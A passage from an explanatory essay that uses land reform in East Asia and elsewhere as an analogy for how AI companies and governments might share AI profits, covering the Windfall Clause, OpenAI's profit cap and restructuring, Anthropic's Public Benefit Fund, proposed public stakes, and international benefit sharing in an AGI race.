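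The new military government, which had made no promises to Sweden, took up Henock's plan. In March 1975, about seven years after CADU began, it nationalized all rural land and abolished tenancy. Former tenants no longer paid rent, but they received only the right to use the land, and the state later made farmers sell it grain at low fixed prices.

### Land first in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan transferred farmland to tenants before most of their economic growth. In each country, the state forced landlords to sell at a price it set.

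| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | 1946 | 1950 | 1953, after a rent limit in 1949 and sales of public land from 1951 |
| Land a landlord could keep | About 1 hectare of tenanted land, none for absentees | Up to 3 hectares, if the owner farmed it | About 3 hectares of average rice land |
| What tenants paid | A fixed price that inflation soon made trivial | 1.5 times a year's harvest, over 5 years | 2.5 times a year's harvest, over 10 years |
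| What landlords received | Bonds that lost most of their value | Bonds that lost most of their value | Bonds payable in crops, and shares in state companies |

Tenants could afford these prices. Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, cite a 1948 survey in which rents averaged 56.8% of the harvest. The 1949 law limited rent to 37.5% and required written contracts of at least six years, which protected tenants from the evictions that a rent limit can encourage. A household that then bought its land paid about 25% of a normal harvest each year for ten years, less than it would have paid in rent, and then owned the land outright.

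In the earlier example, this family would pay 250 kg a year for its land. If its yield then doubled, it would keep 1,450 kg a year after paying for seed, fertilizer and land, and 1,700 kg once the land was paid off. The former landlord would gain nothing from the higher yield. But the state could still take some of the increase, as Taiwan's government did by making farmers trade rice for fertilizer at poor rates.

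These reforms avoided most of the commitment problem because they transferred the land itself instead of promising a share of later harvests. A later government would have had to take farms back from hundreds of thousands of families to undo them. Taiwan also banned most buyers from reselling for ten years so that large owners could not buy the land back. In the median township, the share of farm households that owned all their land rose from 32% in 1950 to 64% in 1961.

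### Whether reform raised the total

Supporters often say that land reform also made farms more productive. A sharecropper who gets half the harvest gets only half of what an extra hour of weeding produces and may decide the hour isn't worth it, whereas an owner keeps all the extra output. Kim and Lee (2025) study South Korea's reform partly as a way to reduce this inefficiency. *Land Reform and Structural Transformation* takes the favourable view of all three reforms, arguing that ownership gave farmers reason to work harder and invest in their land.

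Kim and Wang cast doubt on this for Taiwan, where rice yields rose by more than 40% between 1950 and 1961. They compare about 250 townships that differed in how much land the government could redistribute. For public land, they use how much of each township had belonged to Japanese owners in 1941. For the breakup of private estates, they use how much land was in holdings just above the 3-hectare limit. These differences should have little to do with how productive a township's farms would otherwise have been.

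The sale of public land raised rice yields in the average township by about 6%, which explains at most a sixth of the overall increase. Much of this land had belonged to a state sugar company that made tenants grow cane, and the new owners switched to a second crop of rice. The famous 1953 law, which broke up private estates, had no detectable effect on yields. Most of the increase probably came from more fertilizer and better rice varieties, paid for largely with American money.

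Most Taiwanese tenants paid a fixed amount of grain as rent instead of a share of the harvest, so they already kept whatever extra they grew. This may help explain why ownership made so little difference to yields. Kim and Wang also think the law left many farms too small. By their estimate, it cut the median farm in the average township from about 0.5 to 0.2 hectares. A farm that size would grow about 480 kg of rice a year, which is not enough to feed one adult. Many women left the farms for factories, particularly textile mills.

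The results cover harvests and jobs, not household incomes. A family that stopped paying a third of its crop in rent was better off even if its yield stayed the same. The study also compares townships, so it can't measure effects that reached the whole island, such as greater political stability. It does suggest that people should not count on redistribution to raise output enough to cover its cost.

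But there is little sign that dividing the land first held back growth either. Vollrath (2007), in *Land Distribution and International Agricultural Productivity*, finds that countries with more equal landholdings have more productive farms. Productivity is 8.5% higher where the Gini coefficient for land is one standard deviation lower, although countries that divide land equally may differ in other ways that help farmers. Kim and Wang report that Kim and Lee found South Korea's reform also led to more schooling.

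### Who could make landlords sell

None of the three governments persuaded landlords to agree. Ladejinsky went to Japan in 1945 to help General Douglas MacArthur plan the reform (Walinsky 1977). MacArthur led the American occupation, so landlords could not vote him out. In South Korea, the American military government sold formerly Japanese-owned land in 1948, two years after the communist North had given land to its peasants for free. If the South Korean government had done nothing for tenants, tenants would have had a reason to prefer the North.

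Taiwan's Nationalist rulers had just lost mainland China to communists who promised peasants land. The Nationalists had brought an army to the island, owned little of its farmland, and had violently put down a 1947 uprising led by the local urban elite. They could therefore take land from Taiwanese landlords with little harm to their own supporters, and they badly needed support in the villages. King, in *Taiwan*, notes that people saw the reform as a powerful weapon against communist infiltration. Taiwan could divide the land early largely because the landlords could not block the reform and the government feared what would happen if it did nothing.

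Ladejinsky doubted that other Asian countries could do the same through ordinary politics. According to a January 1971 newspaper report in World Bank Group Archives' *Ladejinsky, Wolf*, he told a conference in Canberra that lawful reform would be "almost impossible" until peasants began to vote in their own interest. At the same conference, M. L. Dantwala, a land expert from Bombay, attributed the success in Japan and Taiwan to general economic growth during the reforms. Growth may well have made landlords' losses easier to bear, but it was not enough in Brazil.

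West Bengal soon became a counterexample. In 1977 its voters elected a left-wing state government, which registered more than a million sharecroppers, protected them from eviction and limited the landlord's share to a quarter of the crop where the tenant paid for the seed and fertilizer. The sharecroppers could now plant the new rice without fearing that a better harvest would lead to their eviction, although they still did not own the land.

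## What AI companies and the US government have offered the public

AI companies and politicians have offered Americans several kinds of share in AI's profits, but few of the offers are as clear as the terms for a registered sharecropper in West Bengal, who knew what share of the crop to expect, who owed it and where to complain if it did not come. A firm commitment fixes the amount, what triggers payment and who receives it. Someone other than the giver can enforce it, and the giver cannot change it alone.

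### The Windfall Clause

The windfall clause is the most detailed proposal and one of the oldest. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) designed it as a contract in which an AI company promises part of any enormous profits to a separate body, the distributor. The distributor would spend the money for the common good and could sue if the company did not pay.

The amount depends on the company's yearly profit before income tax as a share of world output. Under the illustrative schedule, which works like income tax bands, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. The small payments in the second band would give the distributor some practice while little is at stake, and would make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be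 bound.

With world output at $125 trillion a year, roughly its present level, the schedule gives these amounts.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Yearly profit | Amount owed | Share of profit owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $125 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| 0.25% | $310 billion | $1.9 billion | 0.6% |
| 1% | $1.25 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.5 trillion | $261 billion | 10% |
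| 10% | $12.5 trillion | $2.3 trillion | 18% |

The second row is about the chipmaker NVIDIA today. NVIDIA reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, or $310 billion at a yearly rate. Operating income leaves out gains and losses on investments, so it only approximates profit before tax. If NVIDIA had signed the clause, it would owe less than $2 billion a year. It returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in that one quarter.

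O'Keefe and colleagues found that only Saudi Aramco had reached the second band. Apple's 2018 profits were 0.06% of world output. NVIDIA's operating income has more than doubled in a year, and two more years of similar growth would take it past 1% of world output, where the 20% rate begins.

The companies that talk most about sharing abundance earn much less than the company that currently profits most from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. If only AI developers signed the clause, it would not cover the company that profits most.

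Signing early, behind a veil of uncertainty, is cheap because the payments are unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, that promise costs about $650 million at signing, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave that year. If the company's chance later rose to 50% and the payments were about to start, the same method would put the cost at $2.4 trillion.

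Companies also have a selfish reason to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that vast private wealth combined with mass unemployment could lead governments to tax or seize AI companies' assets, and that a voluntary promise would look better and might cost no more. In their example from 1946, a mining company in the Belgian Congo had made so much money from uranium for the atomic bomb that it feared nationalization, so it offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

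### Whether such a rich company would pay

A company could try to avoid the clause by moving profits to a subsidiary, paying them out as dividends first, or selling its AI to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the contract can cover the whole corporate group, that the law requires a company to account for its debts before it pays dividends, and that the price of any sale would count as profit. They don't claim to have closed every loophole, and they are not very confident that companies should adopt the clause.

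All of these answers depend on a court that the company will obey. The Collective Intelligence Project's essay *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that a company earning more than 1% of world output could have enough power to overturn, evade or ignore the contract. A credible promise needs a penalty that grows with the windfall, and a court can impose one by ordering the company to pay everything it owes. But there is no penalty if the company no longer has to obey the court.

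The essay also argues that governments would probably break up or nationalize such a company before the clause took effect. Its example is the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, which the government broke up after its revenue peaked in the 1970s at about 0.4% of world output. These two objections are hard to reconcile, since a government that could break up the company could also make it pay. The Bell comparison is also less reassuring now that NVIDIA's revenue is running at about 0.37% of world output and no government has broken it up.

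CIP understates how much companies would give under the clause. It says a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would give away less than 2% of those profits, but under the schedule the company would give 1.8% of world output, which is 18% of its profits. CIP's stronger objection is that billions of people would be waiting for money from a company over which they had no influence.

CIP therefore prefers "predistribution", which means spreading ownership and opportunity before wealth becomes concentrated. Its suggestions include shares for the people whose work goes into AI, pooled computing power, internet access for the billion people who lack it, and AI that makes workers more capable instead of outcompeting them. It accepts that some of this could slow growth for a time. The argument resembles the case for Taiwan's land reform. But a family in trouble can sell shares much faster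 than a farm, so a plan to give people AI shares might need limits on resale like Taiwan's.

CIP also suggests encouraging AI companies to list on the stock market, but this mostly helps people who already have savings to invest.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, adopted an early rule for distributing its profits. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. Everything beyond the limits would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said at the time that if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and employees.

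OpenAI loosened the cap before the nonprofit had received any money from it. In 2023 *The Economist* reported that OpenAI would let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would pass 300-fold in just over six years and reach about 3,800-fold in twenty.

In October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the restructured company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

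That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had argued that capped profits made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not once there were many strong competitors. OpenAI also needed far more capital than it had foreseen, and investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, which had promised it tens of billions of dollars, could cut that investment sharply if the restructuring did not happen by the end of the year. On this account, the public gave up a claim that might never have paid anything and gained a large and growing charitable endowment.

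Critics, including former employees who had appealed to the state attorneys general through the Not For Private Gain campaign, saw the cap on investors' returns as a promise to the public that OpenAI had no right to break. The nonprofit had owned whatever was left after investors reached their limits, which would be nearly everything if AI became as valuable as the company predicted.

Which side is right depends mostly on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total.

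| Total that OpenAI pays its owners over time | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

Shares leave the foundation better off than the caps would have if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large company, but much worse off if it produces a windfall. If the only possible totals were $500 billion and $10 trillion, the caps would be worth more on average as long as the larger had at least a 2% chance. The warrant narrows the gap by an unknown amount, while each sale of new shares to other investors widens it. Rising caps would also have reduced the nonprofit's portion. Even so, the public seems to have given up most of its claim in the case OpenAI designed the cap for.

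OpenAI could not make the change entirely on its own, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states. After talks with them, it dropped an earlier plan to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general let the final version go ahead with conditions on safety and governance. Their involvement probably protected the public better than a promise alone would have. But they had to weigh a distant, uncertain claim against investors who could withhold money immediately, and many of the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company.

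The foundation has begun to spend, committing $1 billion this year, which is less than 1% of what its stake was worth at the restructuring (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

### Proposals for a public stake

OpenAI went further in April 2026, proposing a Public Wealth Fund that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies. The fund could pay returns directly to people whether or not they own investments, much as Alaska's oil-funded state fund pays residents. But *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the OpenAI page that introduces the proposals, calls them "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI invites others to refine or challenge them and offers research grants of up to $100,000. The proposal doesn't commit OpenAI to contribute anything.

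Senator Bernie Sanders's bill from June would create a 50% public stake in AI companies, and President Trump has shown interest in the government holding stakes in them. His administration had already taken about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, paying mostly with grants the government had promised the company. Altman has discussed public ownership with lawmakers of both parties, and in July news outlets reported that OpenAI had offered a 5% stake.

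At today's prices, the difference between a 5% stake and a 50% stake matters a great deal. At Anthropic's November listing price of $83 a share, 5% of the company was worth about $70 billion, or roughly $205 for each American. A fund that held that stake and paid out 4% of its value a year would give each person about $8 a year. A fund that held half the company would give each person around $80. To pay every American $1,000 a year at the same rate, about what Alaskans received in 2025, a fund would need $8.6 trillion. That is 5% of companies worth $172 trillion, or half of companies worth $17 trillion.

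A 50% stake is also much harder to obtain. If a company created new shares for the public, it would have to issue as many as already exist, halving every current owner's stake. Owners would probably challenge the law in court as a seizure of their property. A 5% stake requires only one new share for every nineteen existing ones, so a company could more easily offer it voluntarily.

A small stake gives the public a claim that could grow. If the AI companies became 100 times more valuable, 5% of Anthropic alone would pay each American about $800 a year. This depends on share prices rising that far and on the fund keeping its shares in years when a government short of money might want to sell them.

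The best-known polls do not cover this choice directly. In a 2017 Gallup and Northeastern University survey, 48% of Americans supported a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI and 52% opposed it. About four in five supporters thought companies that benefit from AI should pay higher taxes to fund it, while fewer than half would pay more tax themselves. This suggests people like the idea of AI companies paying, but the survey was done before most of them had used a chatbot and did not cover shares.

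### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic made the most specific corporate offer on October 18, 2026, about a month before it listed on the stock market. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. It could add another 2% for every 50% rise in its value above a set baseline. If each rise is measured from the last, the fund could reach 15% after a tenfold increase in the company's value (five steps) and 39% after a 1000-fold increase (seventeen steps).

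This is close to a version of the Windfall Clause in which a company gives shares to a nonprofit once its profits or market value pass a certain level. Because the fund's percentage stake rises as the company grows, it addresses the worry about extreme concentration much better than a fixed 5% does. But the directors can decide not to add the later shares, whereas a company that had signed the clause would be required to contribute them.

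The beneficiaries are also undecided. Anthropic mentions large donations to existing nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, and says the fund might, for example, help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement was more a statement of intent than a step already taken.

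Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company that it owns entirely, which lets the fund make payments to individuals that an American charity could not. A private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, which on $70 billion would be $3.5 billion. The fund has no such minimum and has to disclose less. Until the fund gives its shares away, they still belong to a company that Anthropic owns. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control".

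Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offer price, considerably more than the fund. Each founder can choose different causes, and at least one plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children that invests in funds of American companies. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects the urgency people feel about AI to encourage faster giving, but says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

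The founders will keep control even if they give away their shares, so their pledges would transfer a great deal of money but very little power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that one special share, held through a company the founders own together, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A founder could give away 98% of their other shares and still have a say in how that share is voted.

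### What the listing made binding

Anthropic's listing on November 19 gave several groups firm legal claims, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the exact terms of some of them. The chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic shares in stages, as its chips reached agreed delivery milestones. It bought $2.5 billion at the listing, and that sum counts towards the total "on a dollar-for-dollar basis". Business partners can thus sign contracts that make payments depend on future events. Anthropic could make the fund's later 2% steps automatic in much the same way.

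It is less clear whether the fund already holds its shares. Lichtenberg, citing Anthropic's October 26 filing, reports that the company had put 846.8 million shares, about 5%, into the fund, which suggests that stockholders had approved the plan by then. But three days after the listing, Pollard still wrote that Anthropic plans to dedicate the 5%. Either way, the listing did not name any beneficiaries or give anyone outside the company a right to be paid.

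The listing did settle that the board will decide on additions to the fund. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for the share sale, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. The filing describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so they have less reason than ordinary shareholders to keep the fund small. The founders' special share is enough to elect the other three of the seven directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Neither the public nor the displaced workers the fund might help have a vote in any of these arrangements.

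Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Members of the public cannot sue over a failure to do this, but shareholders in a listed company can if they own at least $2 million of its stock. This legal route has become a little easier to use, and a campaign group could qualify by buying about 24,100 shares at the offer price. The group would still have a weak case for forcing the fund to pay, because the law gives directors wide discretion in striking that balance.

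| Commitment | Amount and trigger | Who receives it | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, if a company signs | Rising share of profits above 0.1% of world output | A distributor, for the common good | The distributor, in court | The company and the distributor together |
| OpenAI's 2019 cap | Everything above the investors' limits | OpenAI's nonprofit | State attorneys general | OpenAI and its investors changed it, with the attorneys general's consent |
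| OpenAI Foundation's shares | About 26% of the company in 2025 | Causes the foundation chooses | State attorneys general | The foundation, under their supervision |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Undecided | The public | Nobody yet | Anyone who takes up the idea |
| Sanders's bill, if it passes | 50% stake | The public | The courts | Congress |
| Anthropic's fund | 5%, with later additions optional | Undecided | Mainly Anthropic's own board | Anthropic's board |
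| Anthropic founders' pledges | 80% of the founders' shares | Causes each founder chooses | Nobody, unless a founder signs a binding agreement | Each founder |

Of these, only the OpenAI Foundation's shares are both in place and supervised by someone outside the company. They are what remained after OpenAI gave up a stronger promise.

### Owning AI companies and regulating them

A government that owns part of an AI company earns less when it adopts a rule that lowers the company's profits. Critics therefore suspect that companies would offer the public a stake in return for lighter regulation. *The Windfall Clause* gives this suspicion some support, because it recommends a voluntary promise as a way to win goodwill and perhaps avoid higher taxes.

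The US government has already made one bargain of this kind. In August 2025, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China, and the government agreed to license those sales, which it had restricted on national security grounds. That December, Trump said NVIDIA could sell a more powerful chip there in return for 25%. The payments may not have been decisive, since officials also argued that selling the chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But the payments gave the government a financial reason to allow exports it was supposed to control.

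Taxes also give the government an interest in companies' profits, but few people think it should stop taxing the companies it regulates. The US federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, so if a safety rule reduces a company's profits by $10 billion, the treasury loses up to $2.1 billion in tax. The public's total loss would rise to about $2.5 billion with a 5% stake and about $6 billion with a 50% stake. On this measure, the conflict of interest is small for the stakes that companies have offered and serious for the one Sanders wants.

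A government that owns shares in only one AI company has a reason to protect that company from its rivals. If a rule moves customers from that company to another, the government loses money on its shares, though it collects about the same amount in general taxes. A fund that owns the same percentage of every large AI company avoids most of this problem. OpenAI proposed a broad fund of this kind in April, but a 5% stake in OpenAI alone would not avoid the problem.

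Anthropic's fund doesn't give the government any shares, so it avoids the conflict inside the state, but it could create a weaker one among charities. An organization that expects money from Anthropic's shares may hesitate to campaign for rules that would lower their price. Pollard describes nonprofits that are already expanding to handle AI donations.

Supporters of a public stake reply that waiting is worse, because shares are cheaper before the gains arrive and their present owners have less to lose by giving some up. People who already own part of the companies will also receive their part of any windfall without having to bargain for it when they may have lost their jobs and most of their bargaining power. Norway and Botswana both made an early public claim and got better terms later, which supports this argument.

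That reply is convincing about timing, but it doesn't mean the government has to give up any regulation in exchange. Norway set up its state oil company and its oil regulator as separate bodies in 1972. An American fund could similarly hold shares without votes, under managers who have no say over AI rules. A company that offers the public a stake in negotiations can attach conditions or withdraw the offer when a strict bill appears, which it couldn't do if Congress took the stake by law.

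Most Americans would probably reject an open trade of safety rules for money. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred speed, but nobody had offered them a dividend. Few voters would give up a safety rule to protect a dividend of about $8 a year. Voters might do so for $800, but the dividend would reach that level only if AI companies had become far more powerful and the rules mattered more.

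## Sharing AI benefits between countries in exchange for restraint

The public stakes that American politicians have discussed would mostly pay Americans. People in other countries can't vote for a share of American AI profits, but their governments may be able to trade for one by offering to slow their own AI programmes, accept inspections or keep dangerous systems from spreading.

### Why a share for the loser slows a race

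Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals, such as the United States and China, that can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The model has five quantities:

- *V* is the value of the AI if it turns out to be safe.
- *S* is the follower's share of that value.
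- *π* is the chance that the AI is safe.
- *D* is the damage that a catastrophe would do to each rival.
- *I* is the leader's cost of deploying.

The leader can expect (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. The expected damage is the same for both, so it drops out when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

(1 − 2*S*)*πV* > *I*.

Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of being safe and is worth 100 if it is. Deploying it costs 10, and each rival would lose 500 in a catastrophe.

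| Follower's share | Leader expects | Follower expects | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| 25% | −50 | −80 | 30 |
| 45% | −66 | −64 | −2 |
| 50% | −70 | −60 | −10 |

If the winner takes everything, each rival will rush to deploy even though it expects to lose 30, because it would lose 100 by following. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region", which runs from 12.5 to 137.5 in this example. Doubling the damage from a catastrophe raises the upper end to 262.5 but doesn't change the lower end, so a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, while in Tan's model holding back protects nobody because the rival deploys instead.

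An equal split removes the advantage of being first, so the rivals can wait for safety research to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If that risk falls by a quarter each year, it drops from 20% to about 5% in five years. Over that time, the leader's expected payoff under an equal split would rise from a loss of 70 to a gain of about 14.

Sharing the AI's value with the follower eases this race, but a larger total value makes it worse. The follower needs about 44% to stop the rush when the AI is worth 100, and more than 49% when it is worth 1,000. This result assumes, as Lei and Michaels's model of oil and war does, that each extra unit is worth as much as the last. With logarithmic utility, if the leader keeps 90% of a safe AI's value and the follower gets 10%, the leader's utility is about 2.2 higher whatever the total, so the size of the prize doesn't affect the race.

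Tan's result depends on treating the rival's deployment as inevitable. If neither side deployed, both would get zero, which is better than any outcome in the table. Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose analysis begins before the race. That study finds that cooperation can be stable when the expected harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. The suicide region therefore applies to rivals who have already given up on stopping each other.

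### What an equal split leaves unsolved

Tan assumes that a treaty guarantees the follower's share and does not model enforcement, so the commitment problem remains. If the treaty promises rivals half but they see only an 80% chance that the winner will hand it over, their expected share is 40%. That is less than the 44% needed to keep them from racing, so they race anyway.

The rivals may also disagree about who is safer. Suppose each thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the other's only 70%. Each then has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls a "saviour premium", because it believes the other's system would be more dangerous. In this example the premium is worth 50, and even with an equal split each side would expect to be 45 better off if it led. The premium is larger the more a government worries about catastrophe. Sharing the prize can't fix this, but letting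 each side inspect the other's safety work might.

Early in a race, inspection can reassure a government that its rival is years away from deploying, but near the end it may reveal that the rival is about to win. The side that is behind might then rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining inspection with a shared prize, so that losing is less frightening.

A more basic objection is that governments can divide profits but not a military advantage. Suppose the prize is worth 100, of which 60 is profit and 40 is military power that stays with the leader. An equal split of the profit gives the follower only 30, and the race continues. The follower would need 50 of the 60 to be as well off as the leader. If the leader's military gain also costs the follower 40, even all the profit would leave the follower worse off than the leader. Tan says the winner would dominate its rival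 militarily, so a share of the market is an odd remedy to propose. A treaty between great powers would have to limit what the winner could do with its AI as well as divide the income.

### What countries could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies three motives for sharing AI benefits across borders. Some supporters want poorer countries to grow faster. Others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI themselves instead of depending on foreign suppliers. Leading AI states may also share to win allies, open markets or persuade other countries to accept safety rules.

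They divide what a country could share into resources, access and money.

| What a country shares | Examples | Main security cost | Whether it can take them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Chips, data, training for engineers, technical methods | The recipient could build dangerous systems or join the race | Cloud computing yes, skills and methods no |
| Access to finished AI | Apps, online connections for developers, downloadable models | Criminals or hostile states could use it for cyberattacks or weapons | Online access yes, downloaded models no |
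| Money | Cash payments, a global fund, company shares | Low, though a government could spend it on its own AI programme | Only payments it has not yet made |

Sharing resources does the most for a country's independence, but it also carries the greatest risk of intensifying the race. Dennis and colleagues note that in some models, sharing technology can draw a lagging country into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Suppose such a country has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and competing costs 15. It stays out, because its expected winnings are only 10. If shared technology raises its chance to 30%, its expected gain after costs is 15, so it joins. It would stay out again if offered a payment of 20 to do so, provided it trusted the payer.

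Countries also need several resources at once, since chips are of little use without engineers. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. One proposal is a shared pool of computing power, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly. Its operator could check what users were running and cut off anyone who trained a forbidden model.

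Access to AI is easier to control, since a company can monitor how people use an online model and block dangerous requests. But about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Prices for AI of a given quality have fallen quickly since then, and markets may spread much of the benefit of access without deliberate sharing.

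Money is the most flexible option and the closest to the share in Tan's model, but governments have the weakest record of sharing it. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, but only five of 31 OECD donor countries exceeded that in 2023. A fund that owned shares in AI companies could pay out more as AI became more valuable, without a new vote on aid each year.

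*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) treats stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities as part of benefit sharing, alongside redistribution and technology transfer. This makes sense for a bargain over restraint, because a leading state is unlikely to share much if sharing would arm its enemies.

### Giving benefits and giving power

In strategic benefit sharing, a leading state, most likely the United States, would offer other states money, monitored use of its best models, medicines, or defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. In return, those states might adopt common safety rules, help enforce controls on chip exports, agree not to steal AI models, or give up building the most advanced systems themselves. If this made its position secure, the leading state could slow down and test its systems more carefully.

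Dennis and colleagues compare such a deal to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered countries civilian nuclear technology. That programme may have helped some countries towards nuclear weapons, and sharing AI benefits could carry a similar risk. Offering to pay countries to close their AI programmes may also encourage governments to start programmes, or expand existing ones, to get a larger payment.

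A benefit makes the recipient country better off without much changing what it can do to the giver, whereas power does change that. Cheap access to a medical AI is a benefit. A copy of the leading country's most capable model is power, and so is a veto over when that country may deploy its next one. The distinction is not always clear, because a country could spend a large enough sum of money on its military.

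Shared benefits may be enough to get a small country that was never going to build frontier AI to hold back, but China would be giving up much more. If it stopped its most advanced work in return for access to American models, the United States could cut off that access once its lead was secure. China would reasonably ask for something that the United States couldn't take back. Being able to withdraw benefits lets the giver punish cheating, but it also makes the recipient distrust the offer. The parties can reduce this problem by moving in small steps, or by each depositing money with a third party and forfeiting it if they cheat. Neither measure helps much if one country is so far ahead that it no longer minds the penalty.

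*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that trading AI benefits for restraint would probably strengthen the United States and China at everyone else's expense. Poorer countries that supply genetic material for medical research, for example, usually fail to get a fair share of the resulting products. Most countries also have little of the space industry, despite UN declarations that space exploration should benefit all humankind. The paper suggests looking for countries with something to withhold. India is one candidate because it is the largest market open to the big technology companies and was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. This suggestion fits what happened in Iraq and Sudan, where the side that could stop the flow of oil got better terms.

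### Checking the accounts

Even a country with a written right to a share of AI benefits may not be able to tell whether it is receiving that share. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) draws this lesson from the foreign companies that produced oil in the Middle East. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, paid Iran royalties under complicated formulas. When Iranians objected to its profits or its treatment of workers, the company turned the dispute into an argument about the formulas, which its own accountants understood best. The negotiations no longer addressed larger questions, such as who should control the oil.

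Oil contracts in the 1970s gave producing countries more formal ownership, but governments that could not examine a company's operations still had only "token authority" over it. Training did not help much, because foreign companies mostly taught local people to run the equipment and kept engineering and research elsewhere. Countries that later nationalised their oil still depended on foreign experts.

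Yew and colleagues see a similar pattern in "sovereign AI", the national data centres and language models that NVIDIA and other American companies sell to governments. NVIDIA has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, partly on its own tools. Some of its software is free to try, but commercial use requires a licence starting at $4,500 a year per chip. At that price, a country with 10,000 chips would pay $45 million a year. They recommend measuring whether a project teaches skills that people can also use with other suppliers' products.

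The paper acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Iran owned the oil and the company came to extract it, while an AI company brings its own technology. A 1962 UN resolution recognised each people's permanent sovereignty over its natural resources, which helped governments justify taking back their oil. A country without an AI industry has no equivalent claim to a model built in California, though it may have one to its data, land and electricity. Its bargaining position is therefore weaker than Iran's was. At a minimum, a treaty that promises a share of AI profits should define which profits count and let the recipients' own auditors inspect the accounts.

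### Intelsat's temporary terms

Rivals who can't agree on permanent shares might accept temporary ones and set a date to renegotiate. Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites, began this way. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as a model for a joint AGI project.

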